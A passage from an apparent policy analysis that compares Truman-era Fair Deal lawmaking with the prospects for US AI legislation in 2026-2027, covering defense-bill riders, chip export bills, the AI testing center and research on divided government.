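Anyone who wants to block a measure added to the NDAA has to weigh it together with the rest of the defense bill. Suppose a president values the defense bill at +10 and a limit on chip sales at −4. The president would veto the limit as a separate bill but sign the two together. A president who valued the limit at −12 would veto the combined bill.

The negotiations in step 3 have the opposite effect. Negotiators can drop a measure in private, so an opponent who could not win a public vote may need to persuade only one chair. A sponsor who uses the defense bill gets past the filibuster more easily but still has to satisfy the committees.

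Several AI provisions survived this process in the fiscal 2026 act, which passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20. The act required the Pentagon to remove software from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write security requirements for the AI it buys, and create a team to assess the models it uses. It also set up a committee to study artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, so it should reach the new Congress in its first month.

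Nearly all of these provisions regulate the government's own conduct, which members of both parties are used to doing in a defense bill. The main exception is a set of limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. Negotiators left out the two most disputed proposals, preemption of state AI laws and a limit on chip exports.

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on July 22, 2026, in a largely party-line vote of 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Republicans had attached the SAVE America Act, which would require people to prove their citizenship when registering to vote. Senate Democrats would probably filibuster a defense bill that included it, so an unrelated addition can also endanger the rest of the bill.

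The House version has some narrow technology provisions. Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a ban on Pentagon purchases of certain Chinese-made chips that use silicon carbide, a material suited to high voltages. The Pentagon would also have to report on the American companies that make silicon carbide chips and the competition they face from China.

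The Senate version relies more on reporting duties. It would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Few 1940s reporting laws put such personal pressure on the people who had to comply. The Senate committee also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

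### Three bills on chip exports

Advanced AI models need large numbers of specialized chips, and most of the best ones come from Nvidia, an American company. The Commerce Department already bars direct exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on an older chip, the H200, and now decides on each sale separately. The conditions include a 25% tariff, a 50% cap on volume and outside testing, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

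Three bills that leaders have agreed to add to the defense bill would write stricter rules into law. The table draws on Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) and Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

| Bill | Lead senator | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks, Indiana Republican | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries |
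| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton, Arkansas Republican | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips; make exporters report diverted chips |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Republican | Give allies 150 days to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, then apply American controls to their companies |

The ban on Blackwell sales would mainly restrict the president. Direct sales are already illegal under Commerce Department rules, but an administration can change those rules without Congress. Under the bill, neither Trump nor a later president could relax them for at least a year and a half.

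The 30-day window might do much less. Congress has a similar chance to block arms sales, but only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. If the chip bill works the same way, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to stop a license the president wanted to grant.

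### How the chip bills advanced

The bills had broad support well before this autumn. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the tracking bill by 42 votes to 0. In July Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that senators were trying to add all three measures. The version of the defense bill the House passed that month included none of them.

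Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to include Cotton's bill in the manager's amendment. The defense package also included Ricketts's bill. But the Senate postponed the defense bill until after the November election, which gave opponents more time.

Nvidia and AMD used that time to lobby the White House and the Commerce Department to have the provisions removed. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter asking congressional leaders to keep the tracking bill out of the defense bill. The council argued that foreign customers would lose trust in American products if they thought the government could control those products. Roll Call reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's lobbying. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt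 argued for a defense bill without the chip provisions.

Nvidia and AMD mainly argued that cutting China off would push it to develop better chips of its own. Bernstein, a research firm, expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's rises to about 50%. The forecast supports their argument, but the Chinese government was also steering its companies toward domestic chips. The fall in sales has also weakened Nvidia's commercial reason to fight. Less than 1% of its data center revenue in the second quarter came from H200 sales in China, and the company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

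In 2025, the Senate's defense bill contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Act. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the final text.

In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China denies that she is a spy. On November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that three chip measures might go into the defense bill. Two days later the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said he saw a "developing consensus" for limits on exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*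 (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, but members of both parties kept pressing for the bills.

Before the scandal, the bills already had unanimous backing in one House committee and a place in the Senate package. The scandal probably made them much harder to remove in private, as negotiators had done with the GAIN AI Act. Johnson's statement mattered most because the House had left the measures out of its own version.

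On November 30, the day before Huang was due to appear before House committees, Nvidia announced an expanded export-control program (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). It will require some foreign customers to install software that can track Nvidia's chips for government audits. A year earlier, this offer might have been a plausible substitute for a tracking law, but by late November it mostly showed that tracking was feasible.

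### Where the chip bills stood on December 5

The sponsors needed one last approval, from Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. On December 3 he supported the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. They had also softened the MATCH Act so that foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being completely banned from doing so.

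As of December 5, neither house had voted on the final defense bill. Leaders expected to release the text within days.

Trump's position is harder to establish. His administration relaxed the rule on H200 chips and helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, but a White House spokesman claimed in September that the administration had the strictest export controls in modern history. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants higher military spending and money for the war with Iran.

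That is probably right, though Trump did veto the fiscal 2021 defense bill in December 2020 over unrelated disputes. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The bill included one of the main federal AI laws, the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research.

Congress might be unable to override a veto this time if it sends the bill late. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, and this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill arrives after about December 22, Trump could let it die unsigned, as Truman did with the science foundation bill in 1947. The incoming Democratic Congress would then have to pass it again.

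Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. That seems a little low once every committee leader has agreed, although late deals have removed such measures before.

### Testing, incidents, whistleblowers and research

Export controls restrict who can buy the chips, but they do not make American companies' models safer. The narrow bills that most directly address frontier safety have made less progress.

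The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, still has no statute authorizing it. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress gave it up to $10 million in March 2024 without authorizing it in law. Public housing had the opposite problem in the 1950s, when it was authorized but underfunded. An administration can easily close an office that has no statute, even if Congress is willing to fund it.

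Committees in both houses approved bills in 2024 to make the institute permanent, but neither bill reached a floor vote. Republicans had promised to repeal the Biden executive order on AI that the institute was helping to carry out, and probably had little interest in protecting the institute. The change of name removed some of that resistance. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December. By then Obernolte was also promoting the much broader FRONTIER Act, which may have drawn attention from the smaller bill.

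In September 2024, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, joined Obernolte and Don Beyer in proposing a bill on AI incidents. It would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add AI flaws to its public database of software vulnerabilities and look into a voluntary system for tracking incidents. Companies would not have had to report anything. The House Science Committee approved the bill within a week, but Congress ended three months later without a floor vote. NIST was struggling with a large backlog in the database, so new duties without new money might not have achieved much.

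Whistleblower protection has an unusually strong group of sponsors. Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a senior Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House. The bill would bar AI companies from punishing an employee or contractor for reporting a serious security flaw or safety risk to the government or within the company. Someone who lost a job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to take away these rights.

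That bill had not become law either. Its sponsor, Grassley, chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent the bill to the committee that handles labor, where he could not schedule a vote on it. No large group of members has publicly opposed the bill. The FRONTIER Act would have been a natural place for such protection but left it out.

Supporters of AI research funding have had more success with budget bills than with bills about AI. In May 2024, four senators, two from each party, recommended raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year, but Congress has not adopted that target. The CREATE AI Act would give university researchers permanent access to computing power and data through a National AI Research Resource. A federal task force had estimated that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Committees in both houses approved the bill in 2024,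 but neither house voted on it. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it in 2025.

Like medical research under Truman, AI research has few natural opponents. But the National Science Foundation has run a trial version of the research resource since January 2024 without a new law, so members of Congress could support the idea while putting off the cost. The trial is much smaller than the task force's plan.

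### Bills that failed with sponsors from both parties

On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, the CREATE AI Act, and a bill from John Thune and Klobuchar that would have required reports on high-risk AI systems. All expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act within two weeks, and it was law by May. Thune had meanwhile become majority leader, but his reporting bill did not become law.

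The committee had supported all of these bills, so its approval does little to explain which one became law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had a famous advocate and addressed a harm with visible victims, and Cruz, its main sponsor, had become the committee's chairman. The other bills were cheap or mild, but hardly anyone outside Washington was asking for them.

Several other narrow bills failed despite support from both parties.

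| Bill | Sponsors | Furthest stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates | Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, a Republican | Senate Rules Committee, 9–2 (May 2024) | A Republican senator blocked quick passage in July 2024 |
| Right to sue over sexual AI fakes | Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican | Passed the Senate (July 2024) | The House did not vote before the Congress ended |
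| GAIN AI Act | Banks and Warren | Passed the Senate in the defense bill (October 2025) | Negotiators removed it |

The election bill was as narrow as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and also dealt with fake images of real people. But it would have regulated political speech a few months before an election, and some Republicans feared that it would restrict legitimate campaigning. Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can stop, and Bill Hagerty of Tennessee objected. Senate leaders would then have had to spend several days of floor time to advance the bill.

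The fate of Durbin and Graham's bill is harder to explain by its subject, because the bill was so close to Cruz and Klobuchar's TAKE IT DOWN Act. Durbin and Graham's bill would let victims sue the people who made or shared the fakes, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on prosecutors and platforms. The Senate passed Durbin and Graham's bill again in January 2026, also without a recorded vote. Even when no senator objects to a bill, the House can let it expire by spending its time on other business.

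## How far the Fair Deal pattern carries over to AI

Several AI bills with sponsors in both parties have expired even though hardly anyone publicly opposed them. Small Fair Deal measures seem to have done better, but people mostly remember the ones that passed. Totals for the whole period help correct for that.

### Truman's requests and how to count them

The American Presidency Project has published the number of requests Truman made to Congress each year.

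| Year | Majority in Congress | Requests | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Democratic | 41 | 16 | 25 |
| 1947 | Republican | 23 | 21 | 2 |
| 1948 | Republican | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| 1949 | Democratic | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| 1950 | Democratic | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 1951 | Democratic | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 1952 | Democratic | 19 | 7 | 12 |

Truman made 158 requests in these seven years, and nearly half repeated earlier ones. (One request from 1948 is in neither column.) He seems to have set aside most of his old requests when Republicans took over Congress, since only two of his 23 requests in 1947 were repeats. He returned to the old list in 1949.

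These figures don't show what Congress did with the requests. The political scientist David Mayhew estimated that presidents since Truman have persuaded Congress to enact about 60% of their proposals. A president could match that average and still lose school aid, national health insurance, fair employment and the repeal of Taft–Hartley, the four proposals Neustadt thought mattered most.

In a success rate, a grant for planning public works counts as much as national health insurance, and a refusal counts again each time the president repeats the request. Suppose a president makes ten requests, and Congress passes the eight small ones and refuses the two large ones, for a success rate of 80%. If the president then repeats the two large requests in each of the next three years and asks for nothing else, the rate falls to 50%, or eight out of 16, though Congress has not changed its mind. And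 if the two large requests made up nine-tenths of the money, Congress has granted only a tenth of the program.

Presidents can also raise their success rate by asking for less. Eisenhower got two-thirds of his proposals in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The First Year*, but he made only 14 requests, half as many as Truman in 1949. Counts of requests also vary. The American Presidency Project lists 39 for Eisenhower in 1954, while another count of the same program gives about 65.

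Truman's requests had fallen to 11 by 1951. Fair Deal Democrats knew they could not pass his domestic program that year and "made no real fight for it," according to TIME's *The 82nd Congress* (1951). A low number of defeats that year would be a sign that they had given up rather than succeeded.

Historians also disagree about which laws were major. A Macmillan history textbook calls the Housing Act of 1949 the only significant reform of the Congress that passed it and describes the changes to Social Security as modest. But judged by results, the Social Security changes were probably the larger reform, because they reached millions of people while local authorities were slow to build the promised housing.

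### The same proposals in two Congresses

Truman campaigned in 1948 against the "do-nothing" Republican 80th Congress. That Congress passed 906 public laws, and the Democratic 81st passed 921, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Statistics*. Mayhew's list of major laws has 10 for the 80th and 12 for the 81st. Truman vetoed 75 bills in the 80th Congress, and Congress overrode only six, as the Bipartisan Policy Center notes.

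The Republican Congress also passed very large measures. ProQuest's *Eightieth Congress* lists the Marshall Plan, which eventually sent more than $13 billion to Europe, and the 1947 law that unified the armed forces and created the CIA. Muller observed that Truman and the Republicans cooperated well on foreign affairs but generally failed to agree on domestic policy. Even on domestic policy, the Republicans were less united than Truman claimed. *Truman and the 80th Congress* describes their attack on New Deal programs as limited and finds that both parties were internally divided over what laws they wanted.

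Because Truman asked both Congresses for many of the same things, we can hold the proposal roughly constant and see what the election changed.

| Proposal | 80th Congress (Republican) | 81st Congress (Democratic) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research institutes | Two created | Two more created |
| Science foundation | Passed, but Truman vetoed it | Revised version became law |
| Public housing | Passed the Senate only | Became law |
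| Minimum wage increase | Not passed | Became law, with narrower coverage |
| Broad Social Security expansion | Not passed | Became law |
| General school aid | Passed the Senate only | Passed the Senate only |
| National health insurance | No floor vote | No floor vote |
| Fair employment commission | No floor vote | House passed a voluntary version; Senate filibuster |

The election made the clearest difference to housing, the minimum wage and Social Security, none of which was a small measure. Medical research did well in both Congresses, while health insurance and fair employment failed in both. The change of majority seems to have helped proposals that were already close to passing, such as the housing bill.

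Party control alone was not enough to maintain the pace of lawmaking. Democrats still held smaller majorities in both houses in 1951 and 1952, but the number of public laws fell to 594 and Mayhew's count of major laws fell to six. That Congress did raise Social Security benefits again in August 1952, according to ProQuest's *82nd Congress*.

The FRONTIER Act was in a position somewhat like the housing bill's in 1948, since House leaders never brought it to a vote. New leaders could hold that vote in 2027. But the 2026 election gave control of Congress to the president's opponents, whereas Truman's allies won it in 1948, so a friendlier House solves less of the problem now than it did for Truman.

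### The cases side by side

The table covers the main Fair Deal and AI measures. "The other side" means the opposing party, or Southern Democrats where they were the main obstacle. For the state laws, it means the AI industry.

| Measure | Type | Interest it threatened | Help from the other side | Outcome | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full employment, 1946 | Guarantee, cut to a report | Congress's control of spending | A Southern Democrat rewrote it | Passed, much weaker | Targets in 1978, no penalties |
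| Coal mine safety, 1952 | Power to close mines | Mine owners | Little among its main sponsors | Passed, with exemptions | Fines for all violations, 1969 |
| Hospital construction, 1946 | Grants | None | Republican cosponsor | Passed | Doubled in 1949 |
| Medical research, 1946–50 | Grants | None | Republican Congress | Passed | Fast |
| National health insurance | Compulsory insurance | Doctors | None | No floor vote | Medicare, 1965 |
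| Social Security, 1950 | Benefits | Few, after Congress dropped disability insurance | Nearly all members | Passed | Disability insurance, 1956 |
| Minimum wage, 1949 | Duty on employers | Low-wage employers | Southern Democrats, for exemptions | Higher rate, fewer workers | Wider coverage from 1961 |
| Taft–Hartley repeal, 1949 | Labor law | Employers | A few Southern Democrats | Failed | None |
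| Public housing, 1949 | Construction | Builders and lenders | Robert Taft | Passed, then cut | Slow |
| Fair employment, 1950 | Duty on employers | Segregation | Most Senate Republicans | Filibustered | Civil Rights Act, 1964 |
| General school aid, 1949 | Grants | Church schools or their critics; segregation | Robert Taft | Senate only | School aid act, 1965 |
| Schools near federal sites, 1950 | Grants | None | Little dispute | Passed | Basis of the 1965 act |
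| Atomic energy, 1946 | Government monopoly | The Army | Arthur Vandenberg | Passed | Opened to industry, 1954 |
| Science foundation, 1950 | Grants | None | Republicans, for another design | Passed after a veto | Budget cap removed, 1953 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties | AI developers | Little | Vetoed | Partly revived in 2026 proposals |
| California and New York disclosure laws, 2025 | Reporting | AI developers, lightly | Part of the industry | Passed | Stronger rules under discussion |
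| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Preemption | States | None | Removed from a budget bill | Returned in narrower form |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Criminal ban; removal duty | Online platforms, lightly | Sponsors in both parties | Passed | None yet |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Framework | AI developers; states | Sponsors in both parties | Stalled in committee | None |
| Chip export limits, 2026 | Trade limits | Chipmakers | Support in both parties | Leaders agreed to include them in the defense bill | Not yet law |
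| Statute for the AI testing center, 2026 | Authorization | None | Support in both parties | One House committee | None |

Of the 14 Truman measures, six had no well-organized opponent outside the government, and all six became law. Of the other eight, four failed and Congress weakened four, either in the bill itself or later through the budget. The split is not quite as clean as it looks, because it is easier to call an opponent well organized after it has won.

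Republican support was useful but far from enough to ensure that a bill passed. Most Senate Republicans voted to end the filibuster against the fair employment bill, and Taft sponsored school aid, yet neither bill became law.

Size is only one of several plausible explanations for this record.

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Small measures pass | Hospital money passed and health insurance failed | Atomic energy and Social Security passed; aid to medical schools failed |
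| A disaster forces action | Coal mine laws of 1952 and 1969 | Congress answered the Centralia explosion of 1947 with more reporting |
| Measures tied to security pass | Atomic energy; schools near military bases | The science foundation took almost five years; negotiators dropped a chip export bill in 2025 |
| Organized opponents decide | Health insurance; Taft–Hartley repeal | Housing passed over the builders' objections; several AI bills failed without real opponents |
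| Extensions of existing programs pass | Social Security; hospital grants | Atomic energy had no earlier statute; health insurance through Social Security waited until 1965 |

Organized opposition explains more of the failures than a bill's size does. Doctors stopped even the narrow medical school bill of 1949. Size still matters indirectly, because a broad bill usually threatens more groups, and one of them may have influence with a committee chair. Builders could not defeat the whole housing bill, but they later found a House majority willing to cut the one part that threatened them.

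Disasters mainly affected when Congress acted. They made members willing to act on coal mines, but the bills still faced opposition from the same mine owners, and Congress still wrote in exemptions.

The effect of security arguments is harder to judge because Truman used them so freely. In his 1949 address, quoted in *The Eighty-First Congress*, he called domestic programs "the foundation of our foreign policy," but this did not noticeably help health insurance. The security argument seems to have worked when the measure itself dealt with weapons or military bases, and chip export limits are closer to such measures than safety tests are.

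### Fewer and longer laws

The testing center is the strongest counterexample to the view that narrow AI bills pass easily. It had no organized opponent, and under Truman all six measures without one passed. The testing center did not pass as easily, partly because Congress passes far fewer separate laws than it used to.

The Congressional Research Service reports that 8.4% of the bills and joint resolutions introduced in the 80th Congress became public laws, and 6.1% in the 81st. The rate today is 1–2%. In 2025, Congress sent the president 38 bills, which The Independent described as just over 4% of the work of the 80th, Truman's "do-nothing" Congress, which passed 906 laws. That compares one year with two, but doubling the 2025 figure gives 76, still less than a tenth of the 80th Congress's total.

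The laws that do pass are longer. The average public law grew from 2.5 pages in 1947–48 to 5.3 pages by 1973–74, according to Brookings (2024), and the average has risen further since. Much of the growth comes from omnibus bills, which combine measures on many subjects. Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001) examines how congressional leaders attach measures that might fail alone to a large bill likely to pass.

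Page counts and law counts are crude measures of how much Congress does, but the change matters for narrow AI bills. In 1949 a modest bill with little opposition had a fair chance of passing on its own. In 2027 such a bill will probably need a place in the defense bill or a spending bill, and hundreds of other modest bills will be competing for the same space. A lack of opposition won't be enough, so its sponsors will need someone powerful to support it.

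Omnibus bills can also carry ambitious provisions. The chip export limits would probably have faced a long fight as separate bills. For a sponsor in 2027, a strong provision backed by a committed chair may be a better choice than a weak one that everybody vaguely supports.

### Who proposes and who can refuse

Truman's Congress expected the president to supply the legislative program. Neustadt (1956) wrote in *The Presidency at Mid Century* that the presidency had by then become the "regular, accustomed source of all major initiatives." But the president had little reliable power to get that program through Congress. Neustadt thought factional coalitions controlled Congress in practice.

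For AI in 2027 the roles are reversed. Divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress, is common, and political scientists have argued for decades about how much it matters. Mayhew compared major laws enacted from 1947 to 1990 and found no real difference between divided and unified government. Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, objected that his list combined two different kinds of law:

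- Laws that observers considered landmarks when they passed were about 30% less common under divided government.
- Laws that experts recognized as landmarks only in retrospect were more common.

Howell and colleagues then sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four levels of importance. Divided government had no substantive effect on the number of important but non-landmark laws, and it increased the number of trivial ones. This is the best general evidence for the Fair Deal pattern, because it covers 50 years instead of one presidency. The pattern it shows is fairly mild, since a divided government would pass about seven landmark laws for every ten that a unified one would have passed.

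Some of the laws that gained their reputation later may have passed because nobody at the time saw how much they would matter. A sponsor of a reporting law might hope that it will be underestimated too, though that is hard to plan for.

For the period since the 1980s, the most useful study is Curry and Lee's *The Limits of Party*, which traces what happened to 254 priorities of congressional majorities from 1985 to 2016. Contrary to their expectations, Curry and Lee found that today's more united parties do not get more done. Majorities got most of what they wanted on 20% of these priorities, some of it on 31% and nothing on 49%.

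Only ten of the 254 were clear partisan victories, in which a majority got most of what it wanted over the other party's objections. Nine of those came when one party held Congress and the presidency. The tenth was a set of budget rules that did not need the president's signature. Democrats should therefore not expect to pass any AI law in 2027 or 2028 that Republicans broadly oppose, even with a large House majority.

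In the Niskanen Center podcast *Compromise Still Works in Congress and with Voters* (2020), Lee explained that when majorities succeeded, they nearly always dropped the most controversial parts of their proposals or chose uncontroversial subjects. She also attributed about half of the failures to divisions within the majority party. Democrats are already divided over preemption, and a few would rather ban superintelligence than regulate it. An AI framework could easily fail before Trump has to decide anything.

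### Party loyalty and the 60-vote rule

Truman's sponsors could build a majority from factions, with Taft's Republicans for housing and Southern Democrats for hospitals. Coalitions across party lines are still common on final votes, even though each party is much more united now. In every Congress from 1973 to 2016, the average new law that came to a recorded House vote had the support of more than 70% of the minority party. Neither party has yet settled on a position on AI safety.

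The wider use of the filibuster is a larger change, and it may hurt the second step of a reform more than the first. Hospital grants and the Social Security amendments of 1950 would have passed under almost any rule. Disability insurance passed the Senate by only two votes in 1956, and a 60% requirement would have stopped it. An AI reporting law might win 60 votes fairly easily, but a later amendment requiring testing might not.

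A president's active support for a bill also matters, in addition to his signature. When the House rejected a school construction bill in July 1956, Eisenhower was recovering from surgery. Neustadt quotes a reporter who thought a personal appeal from Eisenhower would have changed enough Republican votes to pass the bill. If Trump merely agreed to sign an AI bill, some Republican senators might still see no reason to help bring it to a vote.

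### State laws and industry support

Congress has passed at least one broad regulatory law in conditions similar to those of 2027. A Republican Congress passed the Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act in 2016, and Barack Obama, a Democrat, signed it. On the podcast, Lee cited a description of the law as the largest expansion of the Environmental Protection Agency's authority in four decades. It created a new division in the agency with its own source of funding.

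The negotiations took about ten years, and both environmental groups and chemical companies supported the result. It attracted little attention. Lee found only nine articles that discussed it in The New York Times that year, none on the front page. The law replaced much of a weak 1976 statute, so Congress had an existing program to build on. Companies also had a reason to want it, because states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own. The act limited new state restrictions on chemicals that the federal agency had reviewed, but left many older state rules in place.

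This closely resembles the proposed bargain over AI, since some AI companies also want federal rules to replace state ones. Truman's opponents rarely had such a reason to accept a federal law. For example, New York banned job discrimination in 1945, but Southern employers did not need federal protection from New York's law.

Industry support has drawbacks, though. Companies that support a federal law to escape stricter state laws will try to keep the federal one weak. The chemical law also took ten years to negotiate, which would be a very long time for AI.

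### Public opinion

Public support did little for Truman's largest proposals. A majority of Americans favored government health insurance in 1943, but the bill to create it never reached a floor vote. Widespread concern about AI could likewise fail to move a committee chair who has other priorities.

Voters may at least tolerate a compromise. On the same podcast, the political scientist Jennifer Wolak described surveys in which about 75% of Americans said they liked elected officials who compromise. In one of her experiments, people disapproved when a bill failed because lawmakers refused to compromise, but they did not necessarily reward lawmakers for making a deal. A senator who helps pass a modest AI law should probably not expect much credit.

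### Delays of ten to twenty years

Fair Deal measures that expanded, such as coal mine safety and school aid, often took a decade or more to grow. The dangers in coal mines, such as methane and coal dust, were much the same in 1952 as in 1941, so a later law could still address them.

Coal inspectors waited 11 years for the power to close mines, and AI will keep changing during a delay that long. If the largest training runs only doubled in size each year (an invented figure), they would be about 2,000 times as large after 11 years. The computing threshold in the current state laws would then cover many more models, and the incident definitions would describe systems that nobody uses anymore. A narrow law therefore needs a provision for updating it, such as the rulemaking power in New York's law.

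But faster progress may also shorten the wait for a stronger law. Newsom's administration recommended mandatory safety rules only about two years after he vetoed SB 1047. It is unclear whether legislatures can keep up. One state with a sympathetic majority is also a poor guide to what Congress can do.

### Do small laws lead to larger ones?

The Fair Deal offers examples on both sides. Aid to schools near military bases became the basis of a national program, while private health insurance reduced demand for a public plan. Climate policy has a larger body of research on the same question, usually under the name "policy sequencing."

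In a 2015 article in *Science*, Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued that governments build support for a carbon price by first subsidizing clean energy. The subsidies create companies and jobs that depend on climate policy, and these companies then lobby for stronger rules. As clean energy gets cheaper, the stronger rules cost less. In a 2018 study of California and Germany, Michael Pahle and colleagues added that an early policy helps when it removes a specific obstacle to the next one, such as high costs or the lack of a capable agency.

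These studies suggest that a law's effect on interest groups matters more than its size. Grants for AI testing could create a profession of auditors who would gain from mandatory audits. A duty to publish safety plans gives almost nobody a financial interest in stronger rules. It could still give an agency experience, and it could make companies' failures easier to see, as inspection reports did for coal mines.

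This research has an obvious weakness. Governments that care about the climate are likely to adopt both subsidies and carbon prices, so one can follow the other without being caused by it. Experiments avoid that problem. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether a mild policy reduces support for a strong one. The mild policy was a "nudge" that signed households up for green energy unless they opted out, and the strong one was a carbon tax.

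People were less likely to support the tax when the nudge was also available, even though they could have both. People involved in policymaking reacted the same way in one of the experiments. Hagmann and colleagues concluded that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and presented the tax as less costly.

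Survey answers are very different from votes in Congress, as is a default setting for electricity from an AI disclosure law. Still, the experiments identify a risk that sponsors can reduce. A sponsor who presents a reporting law as the solution to AI risk gives people a reason not to seek further measures. Truman avoided this mistake by criticizing the 1952 coal law as he signed it.

Neustadt's 1956 essay describes another way a weak law can matter. Franklin Roosevelt had chosen to take responsibility for the economy, but the Employment Act made that duty part of every later president's job, whether or not the president wanted it. An annual federal report on AI risks could similarly make a reluctant administration state its position, though it would not make the administration act.

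### Other periods give different answers

The 14 Truman measures are closer to one large case than to 14 independent ones. The same few hundred members of Congress decided most of them, many of the same committee chairs controlled the agenda, and the Korean War affected everything after June 1950. If Truman had lost in 1948, as most people expected, the housing program might have died and several other outcomes in the table would have been different.

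Other periods suggest different conclusions. From 1969 to 1974 a Democratic Congress faced Republican presidents, the same division of power as in 2027. Mayhew counted 60 major laws in those six years, compared with 28 from 1947 to 1952. The laws of the Nixon years included broad regulatory frameworks for air pollution and workplace safety, as well as the coal act of 1969. Public demand for regulation was strong then, and many Republicans in Congress shared it.

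A more recent example is much less encouraging for Democrats. In 2015 and 2016 the opposition party controlled both houses, as it will in 2027, and by Curry and Lee's count the Republican majorities did not get most of what they wanted on any of their priorities. But the same Congress passed the chemical safety law.
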